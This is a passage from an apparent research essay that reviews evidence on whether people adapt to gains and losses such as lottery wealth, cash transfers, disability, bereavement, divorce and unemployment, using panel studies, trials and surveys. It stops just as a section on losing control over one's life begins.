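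They suggest that the American payments did less because an average of three people in each household shared them, and because Germany has broader health insurance and a stronger safety net. Sharing can't be the whole explanation, because an extra $12,000 a year raises an income below $28,000 by more than 40%, close to the smallest proportional rise in the German trial. The American result also isn't unique. Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024, *How Effective Is (More) Money*) gave some of 5,243 Americans in poverty a single payment of $500 or $2,000. Bohmann and colleagues list this among the trials suggesting that cash doesn't improve mental health in rich countries.

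### Why lottery wealth and monthly cash may differ

A lottery prize can support a household for decades, so a winner can pay off a mortgage or retire early, but someone with two years left of a three-year payment might hesitate to take on a higher rent. The Swedish survey also didn't cover the first five years after a win, whereas the cash trials took all or most of their measurements within five years of the first payment.

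Whether the money comes as a lump sum or in regular payments probably matters less. Bohmann and colleagues argue that regular payments limit adaptation because the money keeps arriving. Frederick and Loewenstein's model implies the opposite, because people adapt most easily to a constant payment. Lindqvist and colleagues found similar effects for Swedish lottery winners who received a lump sum and those who received a monthly income for 10 to 50 years.

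Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes. The Swedish lottery study and the American trial both found little or no lasting effect on mental health. But winning the lottery clearly raised life satisfaction, which people may judge partly by how secure their finances are.

### How much a lasting rise adds

The table gives the effects on life satisfaction in points on the 0 to 10 scale. Converting the German cash trial's result to points assumes that its answers were about as spread out as those in the other two studies.

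| Study | Rise in income | When measured | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues | 29% | First year | 0.06 |
| Di Tella and colleagues | 29% | After four years | 0.02 |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | 29% of remaining lifetime income | 5 to 22 years after the win | 0.29 |
| Bohmann and colleagues | 46% to 110% | During three years of payments | 0.7 to 0.8 |

Relative to the rise in income, the effects in the German trial and the lottery are within about a factor of two of each other. The German trial's effect looks much larger partly because incomes rose more.

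The lottery result deserves the most weight on lasting effects, because chance decided who got the money and the follow-up was the longest. It suggests that a lasting income rise of about 30% adds roughly 0.3 points to life satisfaction, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. This estimate applies when one person's income rises and other people's stays the same. The gain could be much smaller if everyone's income rose.

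The effects on happiness and mental health are less certain. The same prize would raise happiness by about 0.1 points and mental health by 0.05 standard deviations, but either true effect could be zero. The gain in mental health was much larger in the German trial, but that trial was small and its payments were temporary. A survey limited to recent feelings could easily miss the benefit of a rise in income that had made people more satisfied with their lives.

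## Do people adapt to disability and serious illness?

People who become disabled usually regain some of the life satisfaction they lose, but those with severe and lasting disabilities seldom regain all of it. Panel studies can show this, unlike the 1978 study of accident victims, but two of the best-known panel studies drew opposite conclusions from the same national surveys.

### One set of surveys, two conclusions

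In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas compared people's life satisfaction before and after they became disabled. He followed 679 people in the German panel for an average of about seven years before and seven years after onset, and 272 in the British panel for about three and a half years before and five years after. Satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the comparison, and then hardly recovered. Lucas is quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* as saying that "adaptation is not inevitable".

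In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) found partial adaptation. They counted Britons as disabled only if they were too ill or disabled to work, and as severely disabled if they also couldn't manage housework, stairs, dressing or a ten-minute walk. The table gives their estimates of the loss, in points on the British panel's 1 to 7 scale.

| Method | Moderate, at first | Moderate, after three years | Severe, at first | Severe, after three years |
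|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.41 |
| Random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | −0.96 | −1.06 |

A fixed-effects model compares each person's answers only with their own answers in other years. In that model, people recovered about half the loss from a moderate disability and about a third of the loss from a severe one. A random-effects model, which also uses differences between people, shows no recovery.

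Suppose Ann has just become disabled and her satisfaction rating has dropped from 5 to 4. Beth, who was never as satisfied as Ann, fell from 4 to 3 when she became disabled three years ago and has since climbed to 3.5. Beth has regained half of what she lost, but her rating is still lower than Ann's, so anyone who compared only their current ratings would wrongly conclude that disability gets harder to bear with time.

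The British data contain many people like Beth. Those who later became disabled averaged about 4.8 in the two years beforehand, compared with 5.3 for people without a disability. Because of this earlier gap, the fixed-effects estimates are probably more accurate.

Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that Lucas found less adaptation because his method resembles a random-effects model, but they admit that they couldn't fully reconcile the results. They still found adaptation when they applied a multilevel model, the kind Lucas used, to 248 people in the German panel. Their own evidence is also weaker than it looks in the table. Among 61 Britons who became disabled and stayed disabled for at least two more years, average satisfaction fell from 4.8 to 3.7 and then rose to 4.1, but that rise was small enough to be due to chance.

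Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) raises a different objection to Lucas's result. Many people who become disabled are old and in declining health, so they may be adapting to each loss while suffering new ones. Their lack of recovery is therefore weak evidence about a 30-year-old who loses a leg and then stays healthy. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) found that satisfaction did return in time among German men aged 21 to 58. But the study also used fixed effects, so the men's ages may not explain why its result differs from Lucas's.

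Later studies mostly support partial adaptation. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed 9,543 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction dropped sharply and then partly recovered, while their ratings of their own health recovered less. Many seem to have become more satisfied without thinking their health had improved as much, as we would expect if they were adapting.

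How far people recover depends on the disability and on the person. In a doctoral thesis on working-age Britons, Poole (2022) found that severity had the largest influence on well-being, and that a severe disability, even a short-term one, lowered well-being by about half a point on a 7-point scale in its first year. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* compared people four years after they became disabled and found that moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones.

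The measured size of the loss also depends on the question used. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, studied this loss of agency in more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to need help with, or struggle at, everyday tasks such as dressing. At the onset, scores on the standard life satisfaction question fell by 0.11 standard deviations. This was about half the fall of 0.23 on CASP, a questionnaire about control, autonomy, self-realisation and pleasure.

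Together, the panels suggest that people go on minding a severe disability, so its *c* in Frederick and Loewenstein's model is negative. A reasonable estimate is that people who can no longer work recover about a third of their lost well-being within three years, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to well over half.

### Born with a disability

People disabled from birth often report higher well-being than people who became disabled later. Replication Index describes a 2014 study by the psychologist Kathleen Bogart that found this among people with mobility disabilities. The age at which the disability began predicted their satisfaction, but the number of years they had lived with it did not. People who had acquired a disability were less satisfied than those born with one, even after decades.

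This is hard to explain with a simple theory of adaptation, in which the gap should close with enough time. Replication Index suggests that people judge their lives against an ideal. Someone born without the use of her legs forms her ambitions with that in mind, but someone injured at 40 has to revise ambitions that depended on walking, and may never finish doing so. Bogart's results suggest that identity also matters, since people born with a disability were more likely to see it as a positive part of who they were, and this partly accounted for their higher satisfaction.

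Her study compared different people at one time, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of condition they had. But if the explanation is right, adults who lose control over their lives and remember having it might mind its absence for the rest of their lives, while their children, who never had it, might report being satisfied.

### Good moods on dialysis

Sociologists use the term "disability paradox" for the finding that many people with serious disabilities rate their lives as good, even though outsiders expect them to be miserable. In one early study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

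Healthy people could misjudge what living with an illness is like, but patients could also misreport it. They might exaggerate how happy they are to please their carers or avoid sounding like complainers, or they might forget their bad hours when asked to sum up. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tried to get around this by recording moods as they happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 patients with kidney failure who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, and to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the devices beeped at random moments, usually about every 90 minutes, and people recorded how they had felt just before the beep.

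On a mood scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), dialysis patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted that their mood would be unpleasant on average (−0.38).

A study of this size could have missed a modest difference. The results are compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.3 points, which would matter to the patients but is only a quarter of the gap healthy people expected. Riis and colleagues also had no measurements from before the illness, so they inferred adaptation by comparing patients with healthy people.

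Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and cheerful patients may have been more likely to agree. To check, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to patients who had refused, and about 100 answered. Their average mood was 0.74, almost the same as the participants'. Selection is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the patients who had refused described their mood in a typical week rather than reporting it moment by moment.

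### Happiness in locked-in syndrome

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to complete a questionnaire. Of the 65 whose answers they analysed, 47 (72%) reported being happy and 18 reported being unhappy.

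Patients with locked-in syndrome rated their well-being on an unusual scale, where +5 stood for the best period of their life before the syndrome and −5 for the worst (HealthDay, *Majority of Locked-In Syndrome Patients Happy*). Tying the ends of the scale to real memories makes patients less likely to recalibrate it, although memories can change too.

The sample is the main weakness. Only 91 of the 168 responded, and The NESS (2011), a sceptics' blog, points out that the most depressed patients may have been too apathetic to take part. Relatives were often present, and carers wrote down the answers, so some patients may have hidden their unhappiness. Association members probably also have more stable health and more company than other patients. If everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, the happy share would be 28%. The true share is very likely higher, but the study can't show that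 most locked-in patients are happy.

A survey can show that some people with locked-in syndrome are happy, and their happiness may last. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life. These 39 included only patients who survived until the second survey. How disabled a patient was in 2007 did not predict quality of life six years later.

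How long patients have been locked in probably affects their happiness early on. According to Medical Xpress' *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011), many of the unhappy patients in Bruno's survey had been locked in for less than a year.

### A colostomy for six months or for life

In a colostomy, a surgeon brings part of the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, and surgeons can later reverse others. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues predicted that patients with permanent colostomies would become happier than those with reversible ones, even though almost anyone would choose a reversible one. They reasoned that the hope of a cure stops people from getting used to their condition.

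Researchers sent surveys to patients one week, one month and six months after they left hospital. The main sample was 71 patients with a colostomy or a similar operation on the small intestine. The operation was reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30.

| | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
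| Cantril ladder (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Cantril ladder (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The two groups' scores diverged significantly on both measures. The rise among patients with permanent colostomies was significant on its own, but the fall among those with reversible ones was not. The data therefore support the claim that people with reversible colostomies failed to adapt, but not the stronger claim that hope made them less happy than they had been. Symptoms don't seem to explain the difference, since both groups found leaks and similar problems about equally bothersome.

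Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might make it harder to adapt. Accepting a loss hurts, so people put it off if they think they may not have to. Adjusting may seem like wasted effort if the problem will soon be gone. People also find it harder to make sense of a situation that is still unsettled. And a patient who expects to be well by spring keeps comparing life now with life after recovery.

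The evidence is weak, though. By six months only 45 of the 71 were still returning surveys, and 12 of those had already had their colostomies reversed, so their scores no longer counted. That left 33 people, 19 with permanent colostomies and 14 with reversible ones. The 14 were still waiting for a reversal that others had already had. Some may have been waiting because they had healed badly, and others may have been disappointed by the delay.

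The researchers could not randomly assign patients to a permanent colostomy. Anatomy mostly determines who gets one, which makes the comparison fairer, but the groups still differed. Cancer was the cause for 18 of the 30 patients in the permanent group and only 7 of the 41 in the reversible group, and surviving cancer might raise a person's satisfaction for reasons unrelated to the colostomy. The researchers adjusted for this, but the small sample limited how well they could do so.

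Kohler and Vanhoutte's finding that older people recovered better from short-term disability does not contradict the colostomy study. Those older people had regained their abilities, while everyone compared in the colostomy study still had the condition and differed in whether they expected it to end.

Believing that a loss is permanent may therefore speed up adaptation, although a larger study could easily overturn this conclusion. If the same applies to losing control over one's life, people who expect to regain it would stay dissatisfied, while people who had given up hope would become satisfied again. Satisfaction surveys would then be least sensitive to losses that people think are permanent.

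### Content, but wanting the function back

A patient can be in good spirits and still want to be well. Riis and colleagues asked the dialysis patients to estimate what their average mood would be if they had never had kidney disease. They estimated 1.16, far above the 0.70 they reported and well above the healthy group's 0.83. They probably overestimated how much happier they would be, but they clearly still thought their health mattered, despite their good mood.

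Health economists use the time trade-off to estimate how much a lost function matters. They ask people how many years of life they would give up to be rid of a condition. Someone who thinks ten years with a colostomy is as good as eight years in full health values life with a colostomy at 0.8.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, surveyed 95 people living with a colostomy, 100 whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, meaning they would have given up more of their lives to avoid it. Their answers were close to those of the public, most of whom had never had one.

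Smith and colleagues think the former patients may have relied on a general belief that a colostomy must ruin a person's life, rather than on accurate memories of their own experience. The 2009 study suggests that their low valuations could be partly accurate. All the former patients had had reversible colostomies, so if hope does prevent adaptation, they may really have been unhappier with a colostomy than the permanent patients were.

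The public's answers also have a problem. Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that when sighted people say what they would give up to avoid blindness, "we are measuring fear". But a patient's mood may not reflect everything she cares about. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, and may fear illness because of how it affects these things.

The locked-in patients' reported happiness could differ widely from their other judgements. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 58% said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, though only 7% wished for euthanasia. Since 72% were happy, at least 30% must have been both happy and against resuscitation, if everyone answered both questions. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

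### The reply from disabled people

Many disabled people and disability scholars object to calling this a paradox. They say disabled people report good lives because they have them, and that this seems puzzling only to people who assume disability is a tragedy. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that we should not dismiss what disabled people say about their well-being as mere adjustment to a bad situation. People don't usually look for a special explanation when a non-disabled person says they are content.

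People can also recover by regaining abilities, not only by caring less about what they lost. A man who goes blind can learn Braille, find his way around the city and take up work that suits him. If he then reports that his life has improved, he is right. Oswald and Powdthavee mention Braille as a possible complication for their estimates, because learning it changes more than a person's feelings.

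Outsiders' mistakes support the objection. Healthy people were badly wrong about dialysis, and people who know the patients make similar mistakes. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that patients' quality of life in earlier studies was better than carers and relatives assumed. Patients don't play down every condition, either. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with chronic pain rated it as worse than people without it did.

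The strongest evidence against a complete defence of the high ratings is disabled people's own answers in the panel surveys. On average, they report lower satisfaction than before they became disabled, often for years. Some of that loss comes from poverty, isolation and inaccessible buildings, which a society could change, but we can't tell from the surveys how much.

If we should believe people who say they live well with a disability, we should also believe people who say they live well with less control, as long as they know what they have lost. A woman on dialysis knows what her kidneys no longer do and has judged her life with that in mind. But when a shop worker doesn't know she has lost any control to scheduling software that ignores her preferences, her satisfaction doesn't show whether she would accept the loss.

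## Which losses leave a lasting mark?

Losing a partner lowers life satisfaction more at first than losing a job does, but most widowed people return to their earlier level within about three years. Many unemployed people, by contrast, stay less satisfied for as long as they are out of work. The size of the initial drop therefore doesn't reliably predict how long it will last.

Whether an event sounds good or bad also matters little to how it affects well-being. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight events, including bereavement, divorce and retirement. The events differed in their effects, but how desirable they seemed did not explain the differences. Most of them affected life satisfaction more strongly and consistently than moods and emotions.

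### Widowhood and divorce

In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues applied a fixed-effects model to West Germans' life-satisfaction answers from 1984 to 2003. Satisfaction fell further among the 377 women and 123 men who lost a spouse than after any of the other five events studied, but most of the drop was gone after two years. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2015), Odermatt and Stutzer used the same panel for 1991 to 2004 and put the initial drop after a spouse's death at 1.23 points on the 0 to 10 scale. They could no longer detect a drop after three years.

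Yearly interviews blur this recovery because they group together widows interviewed one month and eleven months after the death as being in their first year. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) dated events to within three months instead of twelve and showed adaptation more clearly, especially after bad events.

Losses also tend to come together. If a man loses his job in March and his partner leaves in October, a model that includes only unemployment will attribute all his unhappiness to the job loss. That may be right if she left because he was out of work. But if she left in January, before he lost his job, the model should control for the separation. Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2025), in *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, therefore controlled only for events that came earlier. Among 40,121 Germans, separation, unemployment and the death of a partner or child all lowered satisfaction.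 The choice of model made little difference to the results for bereavement and work, and a small but consistent difference for relationships. Dolan (2024), in *Happiness and life events*, reports that the deaths of partners and children caused the largest falls.

Divorce is harder to interpret because much of the unhappiness comes before it. Clark and colleagues found complete adaptation, and people who had divorced at least five years earlier were more satisfied than at their baseline. But men's satisfaction had begun to fall up to four years before the divorce, and women's two years before, so the baseline includes some of the worst years of the marriage and is easier to regain. Krämer and colleagues treated separation and divorce as different events and found a clear drop only for separation. Krämer told Dolan that most of the fall happens when couples part, and that people have mixed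 feelings about the legal process afterwards.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes Replication Index, thinks that people get over a divorce but not over lacking a partner. He compared Germans who did or didn't have a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016:

| Had a partner in | Average life satisfaction (0–10) |
|---|---|
| 2008, 2012 and 2016 | 7.27 |
| 2008 and 2012 only | 6.36 |
| 2008 only | 6.71 |
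| None of the three years | 6.70 |

People who had lost a partner recently were the least satisfied. Those who had lost one longer ago were more satisfied, but only to about the level of people who had been single throughout.

This seems to contradict the full recovery that Clark and colleagues found. New relationships explain part of the difference, since 49% of divorced people in the German panel had a partner in 2008 and still counted as divorced until they remarried. New partners can't explain much of the recovery from widowhood, because only 18% of widowed people had one. If a partner adds half a point, that would raise the average for all widowed people by about a tenth of a point. Schimmack's table also compares different people, some of whom may have been less satisfied to begin with, rather than following the same people over time. Evidence that does follow the same people deserves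 more weight, so most widowed people probably recover, though perhaps not quite completely.

### What a control group adds

As with marriage, a return to the old level can hide a lasting effect. Suppose a widow's well-being is back at 7 five years after her husband's death. If similar women whose husbands are alive have meanwhile gone from 7 to 7.3, she is probably 0.3 points worse off than she would have been. If they have slipped to 6.7, she is doing better than expected.

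An apparently lasting loss can also disappear when researchers add a control group. A man who finds work after a year of unemployment may be less satisfied at 42 than he was at 35 simply because he is older. According to Replication Index, early evidence that unemployment lowers satisfaction even after people find new work did not hold up in studies with better controls, such as *Testing Set-Point Theory in a Swiss National Sample* (Anusic, Yap and Lucas, 2014).

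*Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who had gone through various stressful events with matched controls. Life satisfaction, self-esteem, belonging, meaning and gratitude stayed fairly stable over a year. This is reassuring about the average stressor, but measurements taken a year apart can miss a drop from which people have already recovered.

### Being out of work

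Unemployment is the best-documented exception to adaptation. The table shows how much less satisfied the same people were when unemployed than when employed, calculated from the estimates of Clark and colleagues, who held income and health constant.

| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 1–2 years | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| 2–3 years | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 3–4 years | 0.90 | 0.51 |
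| 4–5 years | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| 5 years or more | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The men show no steady recovery. Their smaller loss after five years could be due to chance, since few people stay unemployed that long. The women's losses look smaller, but the estimates beyond four years are too imprecise to show whether the women adapted.

Being laid off had a much shorter effect, lowering satisfaction in the year it happened and the year before, but not for long afterwards. This is the effect of the dismissal itself, because the model also accounted for whether people were currently employed. People seem to recover from the dismissal but remain less satisfied while they are out of work.

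Krämer told Dolan that his team found "relatively small and transient decreases" after unemployment. His remark that a new job is now easier to find suggests that his estimates include people who had gone back to work. Clark and colleagues measured the effect only while people remained unemployed, which may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. However, Odermatt and Stutzer also included people who found new jobs, and satisfaction in their sample still hadn't fully recovered after five years.

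The period studied probably matters too. Krämer said that unemployment hurt more in the 1990s and early 2000s, when German unemployment was much higher, and the older studies draw mostly on those years. The lasting loss they found may have been partly due to a bad labour market.

### Does unemployment leave a scar?

*Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) found that people's satisfaction didn't fully recover even after they returned to work, and that earlier unemployment didn't soften the next spell. *Does it Really Feel the Same?* found that satisfaction generally falls with repeated unemployment, but that people are more satisfied at a second divorce than at their first.

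*The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 East Germans who were 23 in 1996, when half of them had been affected by unemployment. By 2016 only 2% were out of work, but those who had ever been unemployed were still less satisfied with their lives than those who hadn't. The effect of unemployment seems to have lasted twenty years, but *Does it Really Feel the Same?* found that people with repeated spells of unemployment were already less satisfied before the first one, so some of the East German gap may have existed before any of them lost work.

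Any lasting loss of life satisfaction after unemployment may come from worry about the future. Knabe and Rätzel found in 2011 that past unemployment makes people more afraid of losing their jobs again. Once they held this fear constant, they found that past unemployment had no further effect on life satisfaction. A woman who has been back at work for three years may be less satisfied because she expects another layoff, and a secure job might restore her satisfaction.

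### Unhappy with life, content with the day

Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, asked whether the long-term unemployed also feel worse from hour to hour. In 2008 they interviewed 348 long-term unemployed people and 366 full-time employees in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person divided the previous day into activities and rated how strongly they had felt various emotions during each one. The researchers subtracted the average negative rating from the average positive one to get net affect, *A*, and weighted each activity *j* by its share of waking time, *h*:

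$$A_{day} = \sum_j h_j A_j$$

Suppose an employee spends half her waking day at work with a net affect of 3 and the other half at leisure with a net affect of 6. Her average is 4.5. An unemployed neighbour has leisure all day but enjoys it less, with a net affect of 4.5, so his average is the same. On Sunday, when she is off work, her average rises to 6 while his stays at 4.5.

The real results followed this invented pattern. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives than employees and felt sadder during similar activities. But on weekdays they were spared work, which employees ranked among their least enjoyable activities, so the difference in mood almost disappeared. On Sundays, employees felt better than the unemployed.

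Knabe and colleagues conclude that the unemployed adapt in their daily feelings but still want a job. But they interviewed people only once, so they couldn't observe anyone adapting. Only about 15% of the unemployed people they approached took part, and those who did may have been in better spirits than the rest.

Some American evidence is less encouraging. Krueger (2012), in *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment*, reports that unemployed people were sadder than employed people on an average day, even though they had more leisure. Their sadness fell significantly when they found work. Because the survey followed the same people over time, this drop is better evidence that joblessness causes sadness than the comparison between the two groups. But sadness is only one emotion, so someone can be sadder without having a worse day overall.

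In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe argue that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when asked to reflect on their lives. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021) likewise conclude in *Happiness, Work, and Identity* that unemployment leaves mood mostly unchanged. Knabe co-wrote all three works, so they aren't independent. Unemployment probably does lower mood, but much less than it lowers life satisfaction. A survey that asked only how people felt yesterday could therefore miss most of the harm of unemployment.

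### What changes at retirement

A long-term unemployed man who retires at 63 has about the same income and free time as before, and still no job. Yet *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that retirement makes people like him more satisfied, which suggests that joblessness itself was not what made them dissatisfied. The working-paper version followed Germans from 1984 to 2009. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before, but the long-term unemployed became substantially more satisfied. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a gain of about 0.3 points, roughly twice the gain for newlyweds.

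Hetschko and colleagues explain this with a theory of identity. People sort themselves into social categories, such as "working age" and "retired", and are less satisfied when they don't live up to the norms of their own category. If *I* is the part of well-being that depends on meeting those norms, then:

$$I(\text{working age, no job}) < I(\text{working age, job}) = I(\text{retired, no job})$$

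At 62 the man is failing to work when people his age are supposed to, but by 63 neither he nor anyone else expects him to work.

In a poster, Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was even larger when retirement wasn't the person's own choice, so it is unlikely to come from people choosing to retire when their lives are already improving. The gain was also larger for men, which they take as support for the theory because men have traditionally faced a stronger expectation to work. That support may be dated, since Krämer and colleagues found a steeper fall for unemployed women than for men and, according to Replication Index, newer studies generally don't find that men suffer more.

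Retirement also ends job applications, rejections and the fear of never finding work. Losing the hope of finding work may help too, just as patients with permanent colostomies may have adapted better because they had no cure to wait for. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of the change in norms. But because people still have no job after they retire, it does show that much of the dissatisfaction comes from what being jobless means at a certain age. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers add that satisfaction after retirement returns to its level before the last spell of unemployment. This fits the idea that any scar from unemployment is mostly fear of losing another job, which can't happen to retired people.

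Schimmack attributes more of unemployment's effect to money. In the 2017 German data, unemployment lowered satisfaction with household income by about a point, and this accounted for most of the link between unemployment and overall life satisfaction. But someone who is ashamed of living on benefits may be less satisfied with his income than a pensioner with the same amount, so satisfaction with income may reflect more than money. Clark and colleagues held actual income constant and still found a loss of nearly a point for men, so money is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

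### Chronic pain and noise

None of the three large studies covers chronic pain or persistent noise, though both seem like losses that people never get used to. Clark and colleagues found that men and women were 0.8 to 0.9 points less satisfied when they had major health problems than when they had none, but they didn't separate pain from other problems or measure whether the loss faded. Damschroder and colleagues found that people with chronic pain rate it as worse than healthy people imagine, which would be surprising if most sufferers had adapted.

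There is even less evidence on noise. Replication Index says that living near an airport, a noisy street or noisy neighbours can lower well-being, but gives no figures for how large the drop is or how long it lasts.

Research on housing suggests why the usual surveys might not detect the effects of noise. Germans who moved house became more satisfied with their homes and remained so over the next five years, but their overall life satisfaction hardly changed. Schimmack thinks housing probably does matter to them, but that people asked about their whole lives draw on what comes to mind, usually relationships, work and health, and overlook steady background conditions. If he is right, traffic noise could annoy someone every night for ten years without affecting her life satisfaction score. Surveys could miss a gradual loss of control in the same way, even if people would complain about it when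 asked directly.

### Why some losses last

One common explanation is that people can't adapt to something that keeps interrupting them. This is plausible for pain and noise, which people notice whether or not they want to. It fits bereavement poorly, because a widow may see her husband's empty chair every morning, yet her satisfaction usually recovers. It also fits unemployment poorly if, as Knabe and colleagues found, the unemployed can have a good day and are dissatisfied mainly when they consider their lives as a whole.

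Uncertainty explains the effects of unemployment better. It can explain why satisfaction falls before people lose their jobs, why it may stay low after they find new ones, and why it rises when unemployed people retire. Bereavement also fits, because death is final and bereaved people recover. Severe disability is the main problem for this explanation, since many people know their disability is permanent and still don't regain their former satisfaction.

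Breaking a social norm can explain why unemployed people are dissatisfied at 62 and satisfied at 63. In Switzerland, the satisfaction gap between employed and unemployed people was smaller in regions where fewer voters supported cutting unemployment benefits, which was taken as a sign of a weaker work ethic. But norms have little to do with pain or noise, since living next to a motorway, for example, doesn't break one.

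Loss of identity is hard to test separately, because Hetschko and colleagues define identity partly by the norms people try to meet. Defined more broadly, loss of identity could explain why people who acquire a disability are often less satisfied than people born with one. But losing a husband after forty years of marriage surely changes a woman's identity too, and most widows recover. A new identity may do lasting harm only when it carries blame or leaves a person unable to do what she thinks she should.

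Schimmack applies his explanation of disability to other losses, arguing that a loss has a lasting effect on satisfaction if it blocks a goal people can't give up. Unemployed people, for example, still want work. In the German panel, 87% of people consistently rated having a partner as important over eight years, and 2% consistently rated it as unimportant. That would explain why being single keeps satisfaction down.

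This explanation covers more of the losses than the others do, but it has trouble with widowhood. Widowed people presumably still want company, and most regain their satisfaction without remarrying. Perhaps many older people stop looking for a partner, or find company in children and friends. But if researchers infer from a person's recovery that she must have changed her goals, the theory can explain any result. They would need to ask about her goals before and after the loss and check whether those goals changed before her satisfaction recovered.

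No single explanation fits every loss. The best-supported account is probably that a loss leaves a lasting mark when a continuing condition blocks something people still want, and other people's expectations or fear of what comes next make it worse. If so, the lasting effect of losing control would depend largely on whether people still want a say after losing it.

### How badly people predict their own recovery

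From 1991 to 2004, the German panel regularly asked people how satisfied they expected to be in five years. The question mentioned no particular event, so it didn't lead people to dwell on a recent loss, as forecasting experiments are often criticized for doing. Odermatt and Stutzer compared these predictions with the same people's actual satisfaction five years later.

Recently widowed people expected their satisfaction to average 5.80, but five years after the death it averaged 6.84. Part of this gap exists because older people tend to be pessimistic anyway. After allowing for age and each person's usual outlook, widowed people still underestimated their satisfaction by 0.63 points. Their satisfaction had fallen by 1.23 points, and it eventually returned to its old level. They had expected to regain only about half of the loss and remain 0.61 points down.

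The errors were smaller for other events. People who had just become unemployed or disabled were too pessimistic by 0.22 and 0.20 points, and newlyweds were too optimistic by 0.13. The results for marriage and disability were no longer statistically significant when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people who had given both a forecast and a later rating.

People might be too pessimistic because they didn't expect to find a new partner or job, rather than because they misjudged their own feelings. To check, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people whose circumstances hadn't improved after five years. Those who were still widowed had been too pessimistic by 0.62 points and those still disabled by 0.40, apparently because they had underestimated how well they would adapt. The long-term unemployed had been slightly too optimistic, although the sample was small. They had probably expected to find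 work, and they didn't get used to being without it.

Experience seems to help only a little. People who had been unemployed before erred by 0.09 points less than those unemployed for the first time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All these comparisons also assume that the losses don't change how people use the rating scale.

People's forecasts are therefore weak evidence about how they would feel after losing control over their lives. Someone who is sure she would always mind the loss might well stop minding, as most widowed people do, or she might keep minding, as the long-term unemployed do.

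### How the losses compare

The table runs roughly from most to least adaptation, with the least certain cases last. Drops are in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Loss | First drop | Adaptation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a partner | About 1.2 | Complete or nearly so within two to three years | Strong that most people recover, moderate that recovery is complete |
| Divorce | Mostly before the divorce itself | Large, but perhaps incomplete for people who stay single | Moderate |
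| Past unemployment, once back at work | Not applicable | Large, though fear of another layoff may remain | Mixed |
| Severe disability | Large, but varies by study | Partial | Moderate |
| Continuing unemployment | About 1.0 for men and 0.5 for women | Little for men, unclear for women | Strong for men, weak for women |
| Chronic pain | Not well measured | Probably limited | Weak |
| Persistent noise | Not well measured | Unknown | Very weak |

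## Do people get used to losing control over their own lives?

People seem to get used to some losses of control, even imprisonment, but researchers have studied this far less than bereavement or unemployment. Most of the evidence also concerns losses that people noticed straight away. The closest thing to a slow loss is among British employees, who have much less say over their work than they did in the early 1990s. Their job satisfaction has fallen only slightly over that time.

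### A plant to look after

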